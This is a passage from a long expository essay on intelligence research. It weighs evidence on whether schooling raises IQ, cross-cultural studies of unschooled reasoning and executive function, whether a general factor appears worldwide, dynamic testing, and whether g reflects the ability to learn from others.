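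Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up from one year to the next. Later years may well add less than earlier ones, so multiplying 3.4 points by twelve years, which gives about 40 IQ points, could overstate the total effect of school.

### When schools closed

If schooling raises scores, losing it should lower them. German schools closed in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and most secondary pupils spent about three months at home, studying for roughly half their usual time. For *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*, Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) tested 424 pupils in grades 7 to 9 late that summer. They matched some of these pupils by age, sex and type of class with pupils who had taken the same test in 2002 and 2012. The 2020 pupils scored substantially lower than both earlier groups.

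This is weak evidence about schooling, because the pandemic affected every pupil, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and many other things had changed since 2012. The researchers retested the pupils in July 2021, after a school year with another long period of remote lessons. Scores had risen by about as much as people usually gain from taking a test a second time, with no sign of catching up or of a further fall. If lost lessons had caused the first drop, the second round of closures should have caused at least some further loss.

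### General ability or separate skills

A higher IQ after more schooling could mean that people reason better in general, or that they have improved at some of the test's tasks. Ritchie, Bates and Deary tried to find out which by studying the Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11. At about 70, the Scots took ten tests, including matrices, block patterns, memory for stories and speed at copying symbols.

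If education raises g, it should raise scores on every test in proportion to how closely that test is tied to g. If it raises separate skills, the gains can follow any pattern. The researchers compared three statistical models, all adjusted for IQ at age 11. In the first, education affected scores only through g. The second added direct effects on two tests. The third, which fitted best, had direct effects on individual tests and none on g. In that model, education was linked to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly memory for stories, but not to scores on the three that require holding digits, letters or positions in mind.

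Ritchie and colleagues concluded that education improves specific skills and not general ability, but the evidence for this is suggestive rather than strong. By standard measures of absolute fit, all three models described the data about equally well. When the researchers adjusted each later test separately for IQ at 11, the model without an effect on g fit only slightly better than the mixed model. A general gain could also have faded in the half-century after these people left school.

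The seven tests also included matrices and block patterns, so the "specific skills" are much broader than school knowledge. An improvement on seven very different tests out of ten is hard to distinguish from a general improvement. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that g is not quite the same thing in each model. When education has direct effects on many tests, the model attributes some of the shared variation to education instead of g.

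The disagreement therefore depends partly on what g is. If g is a real capacity inside each person, the Scottish result is some evidence that school does not change it. If g is only a summary of many overlapping abilities, as Turkheimer and Shalizi think it may be, then raising intelligence just means raising enough of those abilities. The pooled studies cannot settle the disagreement because almost all of them measured scores on separate tests rather than g.

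### Why reasoning scores rose most between generations

The Swedish result seems to conflict with the Flynn effect, the rise in scores over the twentieth century. Extra days of school raised scores on tests of knowledge but not reasoning, whereas reasoning scores rose most from one generation to the next. If schooling helped to cause the Flynn effect, we might expect the same kinds of scores to rise in both cases.

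The most likely explanation is that the Swedish pupils had already had more than ten years of school. If people learn in their earlier school years to sort things into abstract categories and look for rules, a few more weeks at 18 would add words and facts but little reasoning. Early in the twentieth century, by contrast, many people left school before they had much practice at either. Studies of younger pupils support this explanation. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (2022) looked at 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling raised fluid scores, crystallised scores and working memory. In the cut-off studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled, a year of school added 5.1 points on fluid tests and 5.4 on crystallised ones, but they counted memory and speed tests as fluid, so not all of the fluid gain was in reasoning.

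The Swedish comparison was also between school days and days off. Pupils keep the habits they learned in class while on holiday, so the comparison cannot show how well they would have reasoned if they had left school at 14.

Knowledge scores may also have risen less between generations because younger people taking an old test get no credit for knowing words that came into use after it was written. This is speculative, but it would make gains in knowledge look smaller than they were without affecting scores on shape puzzles.

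Schooling need not explain the whole rise in scores. Brinch and Galloway estimate that the Norwegian reform produced 0.6 of the 1.6 points that men gained between the 1950 and 1958 cohorts. That is a large share for one policy, but it leaves one point for other causes. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) describes a dispute over the generational gains much like the one over schooling. Some researchers call the gains "hollow" because they are uneven across tests, while others reply that better conditions let people specialise, so we should expect uneven gains.

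### Practice at taking tests

Sceptics can accept all these gains and still deny that school makes anyone more able. Pupils spend years sitting still, working against the clock and ruling out wrong answers, which all helps on an intelligence test. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) lists test-taking skills as one way schooling could raise scores on memory and reasoning tests.

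The Swedish results are hard to explain by exam technique. All four tests were on paper, had 40 questions and put takers under some time pressure, so better technique should have raised all four scores. Only the two that draw on knowledge went up. The other two may have stayed flat because pupils of 18 have no exam technique left to learn, but then technique cannot explain the gains they did make. Exam technique alone also seems unlikely to account for an advantage that people still have at 70.

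*Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) used changes in school-leaving ages to study how well people find their way in a video game, and concluded that education improves this too. This is more convincing than evidence from exam-like tests, because few schools teach navigation and people can't do it by eliminating wrong options.

Other findings suggest that the benefits have limits. In an earlier study of the same Scots, education was unrelated to reaction time and to how quickly they took in a visual image. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025) examined the British reform of 1972, which raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16, and found that the extra year had no lasting effect on any structural measure from brain scans. These results fit the idea that school teaches people ways of thinking and does not make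 their brains faster or larger. The gains could still be more than exam technique, since people can learn a great deal without any change that a structural brain scan would detect.

Some of what school trains, such as concentration, supports both sides of the argument, because it raises test scores and is also useful in most jobs. People with higher IQs tend to do better at work and have better health, so the best way to settle the dispute would be to find out whether IQ points gained from extra schooling bring the same benefits. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested this. Raising the school leaving age in Britain improved both test scores and several measures of health, but the extra year could have improved health in other ways, such as by leading to safer jobs.

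## Giving the tests to people who never went to school

The Norwegian and Swedish recruits whose scores rose with extra schooling had all spent at least seven years in school, so we can learn little from them about the effects of the first few years. To study those effects, psychologists have gone to places where some people have never been to school and given them the kinds of tasks used in intelligence tests. Many of these people did very badly by the usual standards, and researchers still disagree about what that means.

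### Tools, logs and white bears

In his memoir *The Making of Mind*, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria describes two expeditions in the early 1930s to villages and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the state was collectivising farms and opening schools. He interviewed people ranging from illiterate women in remote villages to women at a teachers' college who had studied for two or three years. He avoided standard tests because he feared that strangers asking odd questions would get misleading answers. His team talked with people in tea houses and around campfires, and only gradually introduced the problems, which resembled local riddles.

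In one task the team showed Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of 30, drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet. Most people who have been to school would remove the log, because the other three are tools. Rakmat kept all four, reasoning that a saw and a hatchet are no use without something to cut. When the interviewer said that another man had left out the log, Rakmat guessed that this man already had plenty of firewood. He agreed that the other three were tools but still wanted to keep the log. Other illiterate villagers gave similar answers, while people with only a year or two of school sorted by category straight away.

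The team also posed a syllogism, a problem in which a conclusion follows from two statements. They told villagers that every bear in the snowy far north is white and that Novaya Zemlya is in that region, then asked what colour its bears are. A 37-year-old villager replied that he had seen a black bear and never any others, and that his people didn't talk about what they hadn't seen. He added that if a man of 60 or 80 had seen a white bear and told people about it, that man could be believed. Educated people immediately gave the expected answer, white.

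Luria concluded that the unschooled villagers reasoned well about matters within their experience but had not learned to use syllogisms to draw conclusions from words. In his view, social conditions produce this kind of abstract reasoning, and people can acquire it within a few years when those conditions change.

But the villager may have been able to draw the conclusion and unwilling to assert something he couldn't vouch for. His refusal is itself a decent argument, because he reasons that only someone who has been there can say, and he hasn't been there. Some villagers who were told that cotton needs heat and that England is cold and damp also refused at first to say whether cotton could grow there. When the interviewer pressed them to go by the words alone, they correctly answered that it could not.

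Later experiments support this second reading. For *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (2005), Dias, Roazzi and Harris gave problems like Luria's to illiterate adults who had never been to school and to adults with a little schooling. With a minimal prompt, both groups relied on their own experience. Unschooled adults do much better when the problem is set in an imaginary world, where their experience doesn't apply. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* (2005), Dias, Roazzi and colleagues used make-believe in the same way with five-year-olds, and it eliminated the difference between children who went to school and Brazilian children who never had.

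So Luria's syllogisms suggest that school makes people more willing to reason from a stranger's premises. They are poor evidence that unschooled people can't reason abstractly. A difference in willingness is smaller than a difference in ability, but it matters for testing because nearly every test question requires the taker to accept an arbitrary set-up without questioning whether it's true.

### Three conclusions from a low score

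If Rakmat took a modern intelligence test, he would probably score low. Someone could conclude that the test was unfair to him, that it correctly detected a skill he lacked, or that it missed the skills he had. People often fail to distinguish these conclusions, although they have different consequences.

A low score for Rakmat could have three explanations, and all three can apply to the same test. He may have the ability that the designers want to measure, but the questions fail to bring it out. The test is then unfair because it lacks measurement invariance, here between cultures rather than generations, and the remedy is to ask differently. He may instead lack the skill because nobody around him taught it or needed it. The score is then accurate, but it would be a mistake to describe it as a measure of a natural capacity that everyone develops. Or he may be able to do difficult things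 that no item covers, in which case the test needs other items, because rewording the existing ones won't help.

The syllogism results seem to reflect an unfair test, and so do some results from the Kpelle, a rice-farming people in Liberia. Joseph Glick, who worked there with the American psychologist Michael Cole, later told of a Kpelle man who was asked to sort a pile of objects and kept pairing things that people use together, such as a knife and an orange. The man explained that a wise man would do it that way. When the exasperated experimenter asked how a fool would do it, he sorted the objects into food, tools and so on. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that the man could think in categories.

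Results also depend on the test materials. *Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) describes an experiment in which children had to discover which feature of an object, such as its colour, marked the right choice. How fast they learned depended heavily on the feature, whether or not they attended school. Testing them with only one feature could therefore have given a misleading picture of how well either group learns.

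Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971), writing about memory among the Kpelle, explain why such results are hard to interpret. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had attributed differences in memory between societies to "persistent social tendencies". Cole and colleagues point out that this could mean people differ in how much the material interests them, in the particular memory skills their surroundings have produced, or in how easily they can use the relevant words. Only a difference in memory skills would justify saying that one group remembers better than another, and we can't tell from a score alone which of these differences it reflects. Another reason for caution is how easily scores can change with training. In Tanzania, a few minutes of teaching was enough to shift children's scores.

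### Skills that school seems to build

Other differences are harder to remove. In the 1960s Gay and Cole gave unschooled Kpelle adults cards with shapes that varied in kind, colour and number, and asked them to sort the cards by one feature, then by another, then by the third. Everyone managed the first sort. Even with unlimited time and repeated explanations, 35 per cent did not make a second sort and 84 per cent did not make a third. Children in countries with universal schooling can usually do the task by about age five.

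*The cultural construction of "executive function"* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which reports these figures, describes a larger study of the same kind. Executive function is psychologists' name for the abilities people use to control their thinking, such as holding information in mind, resisting an impulse and switching between rules. Most researchers treat it as a universal feature of the mind. Intelligence tests draw on it, for instance when people taking them have to put a string of digits in order.

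The researchers tested 283 children and teenagers from four groups. One group was British, and another was Tsimane, from lowland Bolivia, whose schools are poor because pupils and teachers often don't share a language. The other two groups came from the same closely related peoples in the Kunene region, on the border between Namibia and Angola, but one attended good schools and the other had no schooling.

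In the best-known task, children sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then have to sort the same cards by another, such as shape. Almost all the British children over five could switch. The researchers looked at those over ten, and counted how many kept sorting by the old rule:

| Group | Schooling | Over-tens who did not switch |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Good | None |
| Kunene, schooled | Good | 1 of 41 (2%) |
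| Tsimane | Limited | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| Kunene, unschooled | None | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Memory for lists of words showed a different pattern. About 35 per cent of the British children could repeat more than four words, although they were the youngest group on average. Only 3 per cent of the other three groups combined could, and those groups included the Kunene pupils at good schools. Kroupin and colleagues note that people may be able to hold only about four items in working memory unless they use a trick such as silent rehearsal. If so, the British children may have had the same working memory as the others but a better technique for using it.

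The groups differed more when asked to repeat words in reverse order. All the British children and 91 per cent of the schooled Kunene children could reverse at least two words, but half of the Tsimane children and most of the unschooled Kunene children could not. This result is less reliable than the card-sorting one, because it is hard to tell whether a child couldn't reverse the list or misunderstood the request, even after up to four rounds of instructions with examples. In the card-sorting test, at least 90 per cent of each group had shown that they could sort by the first rule.

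Poor nutrition, stress or genetic differences might also lower scores. Kroupin and colleagues reply that, if the card task measured a universal stage of development, a third of unschooled Kunene children over ten would have to have less developed prefrontal cortexes than British five-year-olds. Yet ten-year-olds there herd livestock, look after younger siblings and gather food and firewood, which nobody would trust a five-year-old to do. This seems right, though it only rules out a general delay of that size. The Kunene children also weren't assigned to school at random, so families that send their children to school may differ from the rest in ways that affect the scores.

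Joseph Henrich, one of the researchers, went further than the paper in the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025), saying that much of what people regard as regular cognitive development is a product of formal education. The paper describes the results as consistent with a crucial role for schooling, but not proof of one.

These findings may also be reconcilable with the study of elderly Scots, in which education was unrelated to tests of holding digits or letters in mind. All the Scots had been to school, and if children learn to handle arbitrary lists in their first few years there, people who stay until 20 need not be any better at it than people who leave at 14.

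School might matter because it teaches reading, because it drills pupils in arbitrary tasks, or because it comes with towns, offices and parents who went to school themselves. The Vai, another Liberian people, invented a script for their own language, with a sign for each syllable. Sylvia Scribner and Cole's *Literacy without Schooling* (1978) explains that this made it possible to study the effects of becoming literate apart from those of attending school.

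They published the full results as a book in 1981. According to Spinuzzi's (2018) notes on the book, literacy without school had no general effect on logical reasoning and did not substitute for schooling, but people who could read the Vai script were better than their illiterate neighbours at discussing the grammar of a sentence. On sorting tasks like Rakmat's, only living in a town was consistently associated with choosing by category.

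That last result casts some doubt on the idea that sorting by category comes from the classroom. Luria's groups differed in literacy, schooling and work on collective farms, so he couldn't have separated these influences. The British children also did much better on word memory than Kunene children at good schools, which again suggests that classroom teaching isn't the whole explanation. Much of what we call the effect of schooling may come from growing up in a society that school has shaped, where even people who teach themselves to read, or leave school early, deal with forms, categories and arbitrary rules every day.

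### Skills that the tests miss

A test can accurately measure the skills it covers and still give a poor picture of what someone knows. Kroupin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary psychologist from the Himba, one of the Kunene peoples, who studies herding. Herding takes hours of attention to the animals, the terrain and possible dangers. The psychologist travels to Boston and finds that the children there are very bad at herding.

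Robert Sternberg's team tried to measure such local knowledge in a village in western Kenya. In *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, Sternberg (2001) reports a study of 85 children aged 12 to 15, most of whom had parasitic infections at any given time. The researchers wrote a test on the herbal medicines that villagers use against such illnesses. Children had to identify each medicine and know where it comes from, what it treats and how much to take. They used this knowledge about once a week, on themselves or other people.

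The children also took a version of Raven's matrices, an English vocabulary test and a vocabulary test in Dholuo, the language they spoke at home. Sternberg (2002) reports in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* that knowledge of medicines had no correlation with the matrix scores, and that children who knew more about medicines tended to have lower vocabulary scores. The result held after the researchers adjusted for family income and status.

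Sternberg's explanation is that families were preparing their children for different lives. Most children would leave school early and farm, so many families focused on teaching local knowledge, while children who did well at school spent less time on it. Two anthropologists on the team based this explanation on what they saw in the village. It is plausible, but the study didn't measure how anyone spent their time.

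An obvious objection is that knowing the dose of a herbal medicine is knowledge, not intelligence. Sternberg answers that vocabulary scores also measure knowledge, and that all intelligence tests measure some kind of developing expertise. This is a fair reply for vocabulary but less convincing for the matrices, unless one accepts that people learn how to solve those too.

In notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), the psychologist Russell Warne points out two problems with the data. The same children seem to appear in two papers, but one paper reports 85 children and the other 86. The correlations in one of the papers also have a mathematical irregularity. Missing scores, a redundant variable or an error could cause it, and Warne says that nobody has fully explained it. Even without these problems, 85 children from a single village would be weak evidence.

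A later study at least checked whether local knowledge mattered to other people. Grigorenko, Meier and colleagues (2004), in *Academic and practical intelligence*, tested 261 Yup'ik adolescents in Alaska, where children learn to hunt, fish and travel across unmarked tundra. Those with more everyday knowledge tended to get higher ratings from peers and adults on traits the Yup'ik value. The link was strongest among rural teenagers, especially boys.

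The best evidence that tests can miss skills comes from children who do arithmetic much better at work than on paper. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Most were also in school, and nearly all the rest had been. The researchers sent undercover shoppers who might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out 16 rupees and 21 rupees, add them to get 37 and hand back 163. In Kolkata, at least 95 per cent gave the right amount by the second try, mostly in their heads, but only 32 per cent of the same children could do a written division of a three-digit number by a single digit.

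In Delhi the researchers compared market children with pupils from nearby schools who had no experience of selling:

| Task | Market children correct | Other pupils correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at a real stall or a pretend one, up to two tries | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Abstract subtraction and division, asked aloud | 45% | 59% |
| Shopping word problem without pen and paper, first try | 36% | 1% |

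In the pretend market, the pupils could use pen and paper and had no time limit. Many used slow methods, such as working out 24 × 8 by writing down 24 eight times and adding. In a later version with a time limit and no paper, only 10 per cent gave the right change. The market children were more likely to turn 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. School arithmetic depends on the same base-ten structure, but neither group could carry its skill over to the other setting.

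Banerjee and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Putting the market children at ease did not improve their scores on abstract problems. Offering rewards made no clear difference to either group, and neither did hints about how to reframe or round the numbers. With the syllogisms, by contrast, a change of framing was enough to improve performance. The two groups also differed in other ways, since the pupils were on average a full grade ahead and children were not randomly assigned to work. Market skill also has limits, since the Kolkata children solved only about half of the imaginary sales that involved unfamiliar goods and prices.

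These were arithmetic tests, but intelligence tests have the same problem. The market children would seem worse at arithmetic if tested only on written division, and better if tested only at the stall. Each group had learned what the people around it taught and needed, and scores on one kind of problem poorly predicted scores on the other.

### A general factor in 31 countries

Defenders of intelligence tests reasonably reply that if the tests measured only Western schooling, one might expect the general factor to disappear elsewhere. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), Warne and Burningham looked for it in existing data from Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), published by a company that sells an intelligence test, gives the totals as 97 samples and 50,103 people. A general factor emerged in 94 of the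 97 samples. It appeared directly in 71, while the other 23 produced several factors that were correlated strongly enough to yield a general one. On average, the first factor explained almost half the variation in scores, according to The Psychologist, about the same as in Western samples.

This is strong evidence that scores on different mental tests are positively correlated in most of the world, and the correlations are almost certainly not peculiar to Europe and North America. Some of the data, including those from Sternberg's Kenyan study, came from researchers who doubt the importance of g, so Warne and Burningham can't have got their result by picking only researchers who favor it.

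A test could have a strong general factor in two countries and still be much harder in one of them for people of the same ability, so finding a general factor doesn't show that the tests are fair to everyone. Warne and Burningham state that their study does not show how ability levels compare between societies, because such a comparison requires measurement invariance, which they did not test.

The finding also doesn't show that g is a single capacity. Turkheimer and Shalizi argue that many overlapping abilities would produce the same correlations, and their argument applies as well in Kenya as in Virginia. The finding doesn't show that the tests cover what matters locally, either. A set of school-type tests can produce a general factor whether or not that factor is related to knowledge of medicines or skill at herding.

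Schooling could help produce the general factor, g. Sternberg argues that schools teach many subjects side by side, so pupils who learn well improve on many kinds of test at once, whereas an apprentice learns one trade. If some people in a country have had ten years of school and others two, the first group will tend to do better on vocabulary, number problems and matrices alike, and those scores will correlate. Both sides should therefore expect to find g in countries where schooling varies widely.

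Data from people with very little schooling would be a better test. Warne and Burningham list a few ambiguous exceptions in the data that sceptics had collected, one of which is a study of the Tsimane. This is far too little evidence to show that g depends on school, but Sternberg's argument would predict an exception in a group like the Tsimane.

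## Tests in which the examiner teaches

The Kenyan children who knew herbal medicines and the Indian children who gave change in their heads had learned from the people around them, but researchers saw only the results of that learning. Ordinary intelligence tests also show only the results of learning, because the examiner may not help. *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups* (Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues, 2007) argues that these tests measure what people should have learned several years earlier.

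Intelligence test scores can still indicate how well people learn, provided they have had similar chances to learn. When chances differ, a slow learner with good teachers and a quick learner with poor ones can get the same score. In dynamic testing, the examiner tries to tell them apart by teaching or giving hints during the test and scoring how much the test taker gains from this help.

### Scoring what a child can do with help

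The theory behind dynamic testing comes from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who worked with Luria. Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with guidance. He thought examiners should measure this gap because a child will soon be able to solve alone the problems that now require help.

Sternberg describes the zone of proximal development as the difference between a child's developed abilities and latent capacities. The zone must also depend on who is helping and how, although his description makes it sound like a fixed property of the child. A child who doesn't understand one explanation may immediately understand another.

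Dynamic tests come in two main formats. In test–teach–retest, children take a test, have a short lesson and then take a similar test. In the graded-hints format, when a child gets stuck on a puzzle, the examiner gives a vague hint, then more explicit ones until the child solves it.

Suppose Ana and Ben, both nine, each solve 8 of 20 matrix puzzles. An examiner then spends ten minutes showing them how to look for one rule at a time and gives them 20 new puzzles. On another day, the examiner gives them three harder puzzles, with up to four hints for each. The hints range from a reminder to look along the rows to a full explanation of the rule.

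| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 8 | 8 |
| Second test, after the lesson | 15 | 10 |
| Gain | 7 | 2 |
| Hints needed on three harder puzzles | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 3 |

On an ordinary test Ana and Ben would have the same IQ. But Ana gained five more points than Ben from the lesson, and needed 3 hints in total to his 10. She also needed fewer hints with each puzzle, which suggests she was applying what she learned on one puzzle to the next.

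A gain can also come from practice. In *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items*, children trained with graded hints improved more than children who only took the two tests. But the trained children had also spent more time on analogies, so some of their extra gain may have come from practice rather than the hints.

### Ten minutes of teaching in Tanzania

*Assessing intellectual potential in rural Tanzanian school children* (Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues, 2002) reports a test–teach–retest study of 358 young pupils near Bagamoyo. The children took a sorting test, a test of reasoning about things arranged in order, and a version of Twenty Questions. They then had five to ten minutes of teaching on the skills each test required, and took the tests again. A control group of 100 children took the tests twice with no teaching in between.

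The taught children improved significantly more than the control group, although the gains were not dramatic. The change in their ranking was more surprising. First and second scores correlated at about 0.8 among the untaught children but only about 0.3 among the taught children, so a few minutes of teaching had removed most of the first test's power to predict the second. On the IQ scale, an untaught child who scored 115 the first time would be expected to score about 112 the second time, relative to the rest of the group, while a taught child with the same first score would be expected to score about 104.5.

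The control group rules out the simplest explanation, that the tests were too unreliable to rank anyone. Sternberg also reports that the second scores predicted how the children did on other mental tests better than the first scores did. This counts against the explanation that the lesson brought most children close to full marks, because scores bunched together at the top correlate weakly with anything.

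His explanation is that the children were not used to Western-style tests and quickly benefited from learning what the examiner expected. If so, the first scores partly measured familiarity with testing, much as the Kpelle man's first way of sorting objects reflected his idea of what a wise man would do. This is good evidence against ranking such children on a single ordinary test, but weaker evidence that the experiment measured their ability to learn, because the second score, not the gain, predicted the other results. The short lesson may only have made the test a better measure of skills the children already had.

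Sternberg and colleagues later tried dynamic methods of teaching and testing mathematics with about 1,500 American fourth-graders. They expected dynamic tests to shrink or remove the usual differences in scores between ethnic groups. They concluded that dynamic instruction tended to narrow the gap between minority and other pupils. This is a useful finding about teaching, but it doesn't show that ordinary tests had underestimated what the minority pupils already knew.

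### Whether the gains predict anything

Dynamic tests take longer than ordinary (static) ones and need a trained examiner, so they are worth using only if they add information. In 2008, Caffrey and colleagues reviewed 24 studies and found that dynamic and static scores correlated about equally well with later achievement. But adding dynamic scores to static ones improved predictions of reading, writing, mathematics and non-verbal reasoning. A later review of 14 articles on reading difficulties similarly found that dynamic tests helped to identify children who would struggle, especially when combined with static tests. Tests of decoding words and hearing the sounds in them seemed to become somewhat less effective at this as children got older.

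These reviews suggest a modest benefit. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, a study of a learning test built from figure puzzles, treats the ability to learn as part of reasoning ability. If that is right, a static reasoning test already measures some of the ability to learn, which would explain why scores from static tests and learning tests predict achievement about equally well.

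Other researchers doubt that the gains mean much. In a 2007 paper that covers dynamic testing in South Africa, te Nijenhuis and colleagues found that gains from training were unrelated to g, the general factor, and concluded that this was why they did not carry over to other mental tests. This is hard to reconcile with the Tanzanian result, but the two findings could both be right if a child who has never seen such a test learns something widely useful from a first lesson, such as what the questions are asking, while someone who already knows this mostly learns tricks for one kind of puzzle.

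Gains also have a statistical problem, which is that subtracting one score from another removes much of the real difference between people and keeps all the luck. Suppose scores on each test have a variance of 100, of which 10 is luck, so that each test has a reliability of 0.9. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, then

variance of the gains = 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.8 × 100 = 40

Luck on the two tests is independent, so it contributes 10 + 10 = 20 to the variation in the gains. Luck therefore makes up a tenth of the variation in each score but half of the variation in the gains. Ana's seven points might partly reflect bad luck on the first test. If she could normally solve 10 of the first puzzles but had an off day, she would seem to gain two points without learning anything.

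Gains are more reliable when teaching changes the ranking a lot. Results from the control group in Tanzania suggest that luck made up about a fifth of the variation in each score. If each test had a variance of 100 and the two had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the gains would be 140, and luck would account for 40 of that, or 29 per cent. But when the ranking changes that much, the two tests may be measuring different things, and then it is unclear what the difference between the scores means.

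An alternative is to teach something that nobody knows beforehand, so that there is no first score to subtract. Sternberg describes a test in which adults learn parts of an invented language. The results predicted success in language classes at the institute that trains American diplomats, and were more closely related to an established test of language aptitude than to a test of general ability. This design seems the most promising, although it measures how well people learn languages and may reveal little about how well they learn anything else.

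Research on dynamic testing has become less common. The recent review *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* describes feedback and teaching as hard to standardise. It leaves open whether knowing how much support a pupil needs improves predictions of grades or helps teachers choose better methods.

### Is g the ability to learn from others?

Dynamic testing is based on the assumption that ordinary scores don't fully show how well people learn from a teacher. A post on an online forum proposed nearly the opposite, that g measures how well a person absorbs information from other people, including through teaching, books, culture and gossip.

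The argument starts from machine learning, where a program usually learns a task efficiently only if its designers build in information about that task, and different tasks need different information. So it is strange that any single ability should help with a vast range of problems. But human problems are alike in that other people have already worked on them and recorded what they found in words, numbers and diagrams, so someone who is good at taking in this material will do better at almost everything. This skill could even help with matrix puzzles, since a person who has learned that a triangle is still a triangle when turned or enlarged will find it easier to see what two figures share.

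The post predicted from this that many genes should affect g, because absorbing an idea takes several steps, such as understanding the sentence, checking it against existing beliefs, working out what follows and storing the result, and a fault in any step would reduce the whole ability. Other mammals should have many of the same genes, since only understanding language is unique to humans. The post also predicted that scores should rise as a society accumulates better knowledge to pass on, as they did in the Flynn effect.

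Neither prediction supports the hypothesis much. Almost any theory of intelligence predicts that many genes influence it. The Flynn effect fits the hypothesis better, but scores could also have risen because people had more to learn from, without anyone becoming better at absorbing it. The hypothesis also needs to explain why scores fell in Norway while the country's knowledge kept growing.

Commenters also objected that people with high IQs are not known for their social skills. The author replied that the hypothesis is about learning from a book or a teacher rather than from one's own experience, and has nothing to do with reading body language or getting on with people. This seems right, since a shy student can learn a great deal from a textbook.

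Another commenter objected that matrix tests deliberately avoid words, but schooling and shared habits of abstraction seem to affect matrix scores too. A more serious objection was that intelligence is the ability to generalise from experience, whether or not that experience involves other people. Finally, g might not be a single ability, as Turkheimer and Shalizi argue, in which case the hypothesis may have no single thing to explain.

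### What people with high scores do with social information

*The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) found that people with high IQs copy others slightly less than people with lower IQs do. If g were simply a tendency to rely on others, they should copy more. Participants in Vancouver, mostly students, looked at between two and six lines for three seconds and picked the longest. They then saw which lines other people in the room had picked and could change their answers. Better final answers earned more money. In a second experiment there were always two lines, and the computer replaced some of the other people's choices with random ones. The researchers measured IQ with the harder version of Raven's matrices and analysed data from 74 people.

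For each extra standard deviation of IQ, the share of answers that people changed was 4 percentage points lower in the first experiment and 2 points lower in the second. Muthukrishna and colleagues also measured conformist copying, or following a majority more than in proportion to its size, for instance having a 90 per cent chance of copying what 60 per cent of people do. Conformist copying was strongest among people with the lowest and highest IQ scores. The researchers suggest that high scorers used other people's answers strategically, copying less often but giving more weight to a clear majority. If so, the strategy was not very effective, because IQ had only a weak and non-significant relationship with performance.

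This result is evidence against the idea that clever people copy more, but it has little bearing on the hypothesis about g. Seeing that five people chose the second line gives you a reason to choose it, but doesn't teach you a method or concept.

*The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning* (Vostroknutov, Polonio and Coricelli, 2018) came closer to testing how well people learn by watching others. Participants in Italy chose between two options 200 times. Each option had a chance of paying ten cents, and the chances drifted over time. Before half of the choices, participants saw what an earlier participant had chosen, but not whether it had paid. Some watched a person who had solved 28 Raven puzzles and others watched a person who had solved 15, but the researchers told only some participants the score of the person they watched.

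When the researchers hid the demonstrator's score, participants in the bottom third on Raven's test copied the stronger demonstrator no more than the weaker one, while everyone else copied the stronger one more. When the researchers revealed that the demonstrator had a high score, the bottom and middle thirds copied more, but the top third did not. Participants with high Raven's scores seem to have judged the demonstrator partly by how often the demonstrator switched options. The stronger demonstrator switched 20 times and the weaker one 49 times, and participants with high Raven's scores copied more when they saw little switching. They also earned more from watching the stronger demonstrator whether or not they knew the demonstrator's score, whereas participants with low Raven's scores earned more only when they knew it.

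All these participants knew their own Raven scores, which could have affected their confidence. Vostroknutov and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without telling people their scores. Low scorers now copied the stronger demonstrator more, even when the demonstrator's score was hidden, perhaps because they hadn't been discouraged by their own results. They still didn't respond to the switching. So low scorers can sometimes recognise a good demonstrator, but they seem to use fewer clues. There were only two demonstrators, so the results could also depend on quirks in how they played.

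More recent work also links intelligence to making good choices about what to copy. *Highly intelligent people are more likely to ditch old habits* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which Tiarn Burtenshaw and colleagues taught 570 people one way to open a padlock or drive through a maze and then offered them another. People with higher intelligence scores switched more often, especially when the new solution was better. The tasks were short and nothing important depended on them, but the result fits the Italian one.

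Understanding the problem may matter more for this kind of learning than understanding people. *Physical Intelligence Does Matter to Cumulative Technological Culture* reports an experiment in which people improved tools that others had made. Physical intelligence, the ability to understand how tools work, predicted their progress better than social intelligence did. The learner's physical intelligence mattered even when a teacher could explain things aloud, and the teacher's abilities made little difference. These results support the distinction between learning from others and social skill, but they cast some doubt on the hypothesis about g, because they suggest that people learn a technique from others using the same understanding they would need to work it out alone.

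If the hypothesis is right and g is specifically the ability to absorb what others know, IQ should predict how much people gain from a lesson better than it predicts how much they gain from the same time spent experimenting alone. These experiments don't test that prediction. If IQ predicts both gains equally well, the commenter who called the social part irrelevant was probably right.

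## Why the subtests richest in learned knowledge show the highest heritability

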